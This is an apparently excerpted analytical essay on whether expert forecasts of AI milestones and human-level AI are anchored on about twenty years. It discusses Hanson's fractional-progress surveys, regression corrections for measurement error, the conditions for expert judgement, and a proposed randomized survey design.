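|---|---|---|---|
| An easy milestone | 5 years | 5 years | 14 years |
| A hard milestone | 50 years | 50 years | 32 years |
| The hard milestone after the pace doubles | 25 years | 25 years | 22 years |

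The anchored forecaster still puts the milestones in the right order and revises in the right direction. Experts clearly distinguished easy tasks from hard ones in the 2016 survey, but that doesn't rule out anchoring. The thirteen-year fall in the HLMI forecast after ChatGPT doesn't rule it out either, because we don't know whether the forecast should have fallen by five years or thirty. To know that, we would need H*, and the closest substitute is the expert's own estimate of the field's pace.

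### How far has your field come?

In 2012 the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, described a simple way to get that estimate. He asked people who had worked in AI for twenty years what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in that time. If a subfield covered a share f in T years and continues at the same pace, the remaining time is:

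P = T(1 − f)/f

P, the pace-implied horizon, is the number of years a subfield would need to cover the remaining distance at its past pace. A subfield that covered 10% of the distance in twenty years would need another 180 years, and one that covered 5% would need another 380.

Hanson's own guess was 5–10% for research on probability, the area he knew best, and a few others at the same conference roughly agreed. By 2017 he had answers from about fifteen experts. The answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) varied widely. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning and Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing. Thore Husfeldt gave less than 0.5% for explanations that humans can understand, which implies a wait of almost 4,000 years. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had passed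 human ability twenty years earlier.

AI Impacts put a version of the question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, including people with much shorter careers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers from 2020:

| Respondents | Number | Median P from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
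| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| Less than 10 years in their subfield | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |

The 2016 respondents' direct forecasts agree with their pace answers. When AI Impacts asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of having arrived, the median answer was forty years away, in 2056, the same year the pace answers imply. Hanson doesn't seem to have asked his experts for dates directly, but other surveys at the time put human-level AI only thirty or forty years away. Before the 2016 survey, AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggested several reasons for the gap between those dates and Hanson's pace-based estimates. Hanson's small sample may have included unusually slow subfields, his listeners may have been inclined to agree with him, or people may be too optimistic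 when they estimate a completion date directly.

The match in 2016 is weaker evidence than it looks. Two medians can agree even if the individuals with long pace-implied horizons are not the ones who gave late dates. The match also depends on which direct question is used. AI Impacts reports that respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within forty years put it at 30%, and that those asked about the automation of all labour gave a median of ninety years. Still, the match counts a little against a pull toward twenty years. If the evidence supported forty years, such a pull should have brought the direct median below forty, though a pull toward forty would have left it unchanged.

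### Why veterans imply later dates

In the 2016 survey, respondents with longer careers gave estimates of the field's pace that implied much longer horizons. Hanson's experts all had at least twenty years' experience, so career length explains part of the difference between his results and the survey's. AI Impacts suggests that the pattern may arise because most of the progress was recent, or because newcomers overrate it.

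Recent progress alone could produce a large gap. Suppose human-level ability lies 100 units from where a subfield stood in 1996. The subfield advanced 5 units by 2011 and another 10 by 2016, leaving 85. A researcher who started in 1996 has seen an average of 0.75 units a year, so P is 85/0.75 ≈ 113 years. One who started in 2011 has seen 2 units a year, so P is 42.5 years. They agree about the subfield's history and present state, so they should probably name the same date.

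Direct date forecasts do not show the same pattern. When Grace and colleagues regressed the 2016 HLMI forecasts on respondents' characteristics, one standard deviation more seniority (years since starting a PhD) went with a horizon about 10% longer, with a 95% interval from 15% shorter to 42% longer. If the pace has picked up, senior researchers are right to give less weight to the slow progress they saw earlier, so this result does not show that they ignore it and repeat a conventional number. A fairer pace question would ask everyone about the same recent period.

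### Objections to the extrapolation

**Progress need not be linear.** If a field covered 5% of the distance in the past twenty years and its pace doubles every ten years, it will cover the other 95% in about 39 years, rather than the 380 it would take at a constant pace. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the subfield. Linear extrapolation also assumes that whatever produced past progress can continue. If computing power grew a thousandfold in each of the twenty-year periods that Hanson's experts were judging, another 372 years at that rate would multiply it by about 10^56.

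Hanson's experts seem to have noticed changes of pace. The three who answered his question about acceleration in 2012 all reported none. The four who reported acceleration answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them said it had come only in the past few years. The sample is tiny, and each answer concerns a different subfield, but the pattern fits what we would expect of people who follow the pace of their field.

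**"Distance" is vague.** Nobody has a ruler marked in units of progress toward human ability, and small differences in the guess have large effects. Changing an answer from 10% to 5% adds two centuries to P. In the 2016 survey, people who named the whole of machine learning as their subfield implied a median of 32 years from 2020, while those who named a narrower one implied 44. AI Impacts points out that this is backwards, since human-level machine learning in general should require human-level performance in its parts. (Its counts for the two groups add up to 139, more than the 107 responses it used, so at least one count is wrong.)

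AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that we don't have a good sense of how much research human-level AI requires. He also said that experts' fifty-year forecasts deserve little belief, partly because rewording the question changes them. The first point also applies to his own method, because an expert who doesn't know how much research is needed can't say what share of it the field has done.

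AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. But high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by definition requires machines to do every task, so its arrival depends more on the slowest subfield than on the median one, and some necessary subfields may not exist yet. An expert in speech recognition could reasonably expect human-level transcription in five years and HLMI in fifty.

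Hanson also asked about each field as people understood it twenty years earlier, because researchers can later redefine a field around whatever worked. The 2016 question was about the tasks studied in the area, but didn't specify when they were studied. That difference could have made progress look faster in the 2016 answers than in the ones Hanson collected.

The extrapolations are therefore poor forecasts. Cardie's 2013 answer of 20% implies human-level language processing in 2093, which looks much too late after ChatGPT. The answers about pace can still help to test for anchoring, because the test depends on what forecasters believed about the pace, even if they were wrong.

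### Regressing dates on the pace

The test is a regression of each person's stated horizon on their pace-implied horizon. If P equals the horizon their evidence supports, the weighted-average model gives:

H = wK + (1 − w)P

The intercept is wK and the slope is 1 − w, so a fitted line of H = 12 + 0.4P would mean an anchor weight w of 0.6 and an anchor K of 12/0.6 = 20 years.

The same line can appear when nobody is anchored. Suppose everyone states the horizon their evidence supports, the average is 20 years, and P is a noisy measure of that horizon with a reliability of 0.4, meaning that only 40% of the variation in P reflects real differences in what people's evidence supports. People with a P of 70 are 50 years above the average, but on average only 40% of that excess is real. They will therefore give an average horizon of 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 40 years, which is also what 12 + 0.4 × 70 gives.

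In general, the measured slope is (1 − w) times the reliability, so a slope of 0.4 fits many combinations:

| Anchor weight (w) | Reliability of P | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A reliability of 0.4 is plausible for a question whose answer changes by two centuries when a respondent says 5% instead of 10%.

The point where the line crosses H = P can help distinguish anchoring from measurement error. The crossing is at the anchor if forecasters are anchored, and at the average horizon if there is only measurement error. In the example both are 20, so the crossing can't distinguish them. If the average P were 40, anchored forecasters would still follow H = 12 + 0.4P, but unanchored forecasters with the same noise would follow H = 24 + 0.4P, which crosses at 40. An analyst should therefore choose targets that are not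 typically about twenty years away. Even then, the test works only if P is right on average. If P were twelve years too long on average, the unanchored forecasters would also follow H = 12 + 0.4P.

Other errors make people look less anchored than they are. An expert with twenty years in the field who habitually says that AI is twenty years away may conclude that the field is halfway there. P is then also 20, and the two answers match because the same convention produced both. General optimism can have a similar effect by leading a respondent to exaggerate past progress and also name an early date.

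### Three ways to correct for the error

**Measuring P more than once makes it possible to correct the slope for measurement error.** If the same people answer the pace question twice and their errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of answers estimates the reliability of P. Dividing the measured slope by this reliability gives 1 − w, where w is the anchor weight. With a measured slope of 0.4, a correlation of 0.4 would imply no anchoring (0.4/0.4 = 1, so w = 0), while a correlation of 0.8 would imply an anchor weight of 0.5 (0.4/0.8 = 0.5).

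The gap between the two measurements has to be long enough for people to forget their first answer but too short for the field to change much. If they remember it, they will repeat their errors, the reliability will look too high, and some measurement error will remain after the correction and be mistaken for anchoring. Existing surveys, such as the three-year follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, have gaps that are too long. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), earlier participants received the same questions they had answered in 2016 or 2019. Surveys with such long gaps are better for testing whether people revise their dates when their estimate of the pace changes.

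One test uses an instrument, a variable that shifts the horizon people's evidence supports, is unrelated to the errors in P, and affects stated dates only through that evidence. One candidate is a subfield's rate of progress on public benchmarks. Suppose researchers in a fast subfield have an average P of 20 years and give dates averaging 20 years away, while those in a slow subfield have an average P of 60 years and give dates averaging 36 years away. The stated dates differ by 16 years and the pace estimates by 40, so the slope is 16/40 = 0.4. Random errors in P largely cancel within each group, so low reliability can no longer explain the low slope.

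Seniority would be a bad instrument. Veterans' pace-implied horizons may be longer because they average over slow early years, and the error in P would then be correlated with seniority. Since seniority shifts P a lot and direct dates hardly at all, using it would make anchoring look almost complete. Benchmark speed is also imperfect, because optimists may choose to work in fast-moving areas.

An experimenter can show a random half of respondents accurate evidence that makes the field look faster. Because the assignment is random, it can't be related to optimism or career length. Dividing the change in stated dates by the change in P gives an estimate of 1 − w. Randomly assigning anchors instead would measure only how much the numbers on the questionnaire influence the answers.

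### When experts tend to judge well

In *Competence in Experts*, Shanteau (1992) contrasted experts with a good record of judgement, such as weather forecasters and livestock judges, with experts whose record is poor, such as parole officers and stockbrokers. He argued that the task matters as much as the person. Experts do better when problems recur, follow fairly predictable patterns and can be broken into parts, and when they find out whether they were right.

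Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, although Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying skilled firefighters and other professionals. They agreed that people develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to learn from and they have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

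AI milestones meet some of the conditions, and AGI meets hardly any:

| Condition | Milestones | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Similar problems recur | Yes, AI passes many benchmarks and tasks | No, it arrives for the first time only once |
| Regular patterns | Partly, since scores often follow trends but breakthroughs interrupt them | Unknown |
| Prompt feedback | Possible within months or a few years | None on the date until it arrives |
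| Clear outcome | Usually, though graders sometimes disagree | Disputed, because definitions differ |

Feedback on milestone forecasts can come within weeks, as it did when METR updated its results during the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, or within several years, as with the 2016 forecasts that Alexander graded. But feedback helps only if forecasters receive it. Each 2016 respondent who answered the milestone questions saw four tasks, so even someone who checked every result would have had little to learn from. Weather forecasters, by comparison, can check a forecast every day.

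Nothing comparable exists for AGI. Despite all the AI news since 2010, a researcher who said "twenty years" then can't know whether the forecast was right until AGI arrives or 2030 passes without it. Many researchers have not practised forecasting AGI even informally. In 2016, a third of those asked said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI or something similar would arrive. Researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues think. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, forecasts for HLMI varied widely, yet 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

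The 2016 results suggest that agreement also weakens for more distant targets, though not consistently. Researchers who had studied in Asia and in North America gave similar forecasts for automating truck driving, at 10.2 and 10.6 years, but very different ones for HLMI, at 30 and 74 years. However, they also disagreed about retail sales, a nearer target than HLMI, forecasting 10 and 20 years.

If these conditions matter, the anchor weight should be smaller for milestones than for AGI. Accuracy on milestones would also be weak evidence of accuracy on AGI, because forecasters can learn how quickly AI passes benchmarks without learning how many more abilities AGI requires.

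### A study that could separate the two

A study could combine the regression with randomly assigned evidence. It would need about 3,000 recent authors from AI conferences and journals, slightly more than answered the 2023 survey. They should work in areas with public benchmarks, such as translation, robotics and theorem proving. Each would answer questions about a hard milestone in their own area and about HLMI, with written definitions of both. The surveyors should choose milestones whose typical pace-implied horizon is much shorter or longer than twenty years.

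1. All respondents estimate what share of the distance to each target AI has covered in the past five years, and how much faster or slower they expect future progress to be. The surveyors calculate P from both answers, so it doesn't assume linear progress.
2. Two weeks later, everyone answers a reworded version of the same questions. Nobody has given a date yet.
3. After another two weeks, the surveyors randomly select 600 people to give their median forecasts without seeing any new evidence.
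4. The other 2,400 read one of two accurate summaries of recent progress, assigned at random. One covers the benchmarks that improved fastest and the other those that improved slowest. A random half of each group then repeats the pace questions, and the other half gives median forecasts. The surveyors show everyone both summaries at the end.

Analysts would regress H on the first measurement of P, separately for each target, among the 600 people who saw no summary. They would use the second measurement of P as an instrument to correct the slope for independent measurement errors. The corrected slope gives 1 − w, and the anchor is the point on the fitted line where H equals P.

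The analysts would compare how far the summaries moved the two kinds of answer among the 2,400 respondents. Suppose P averages 35 years among those who read about the fastest benchmarks and 50 among those who read about the slowest. If forecasters rely on the pace, their average dates should also differ by about 15 years. With an anchor weight of 0.6, they should differ by only 6. Nobody answers both questions after reading a summary, so people can't adjust one answer to match the other. Distrust of the summaries won't distort the comparison either, as long as respondents discount them equally in both kinds of answer.

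Each combination of summary and question would have 600 people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 40 years, each difference between summaries has a standard error of 40 × √(2/600) ≈ 2.3 years. The gap between a 15-year and a 6-year response would have a standard error of about 3.3 years, so the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it. The study could miss a much smaller anchor weight.

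The analysts should decide in advance what counts as a slope close to 1, for example a 90% interval between 0.8 and 1.2. The results would then count as follows:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Corrected slope close to 1, and the summaries move dates as much as pace estimates | Forecasters rely on their knowledge of the pace |
| Corrected slope clearly below 0.8, a crossing point near 20 years, and dates that move much less than pace estimates | Forecasters are anchored on about twenty years |
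| The same low slope and weak response, but a crossing point far from 20 | Forecasters are pulled toward some other number |
| The first result for milestones and the second for HLMI | Forecasters use the pace in their own area but fall back on a convention for HLMI |

The last result is what research on expert judgement would lead us to expect. Even the first result would show only that forecasters' dates follow their beliefs about the field's pace. To find out whether those beliefs were accurate, the surveyors would have to score the milestone forecasts as their dates passed.
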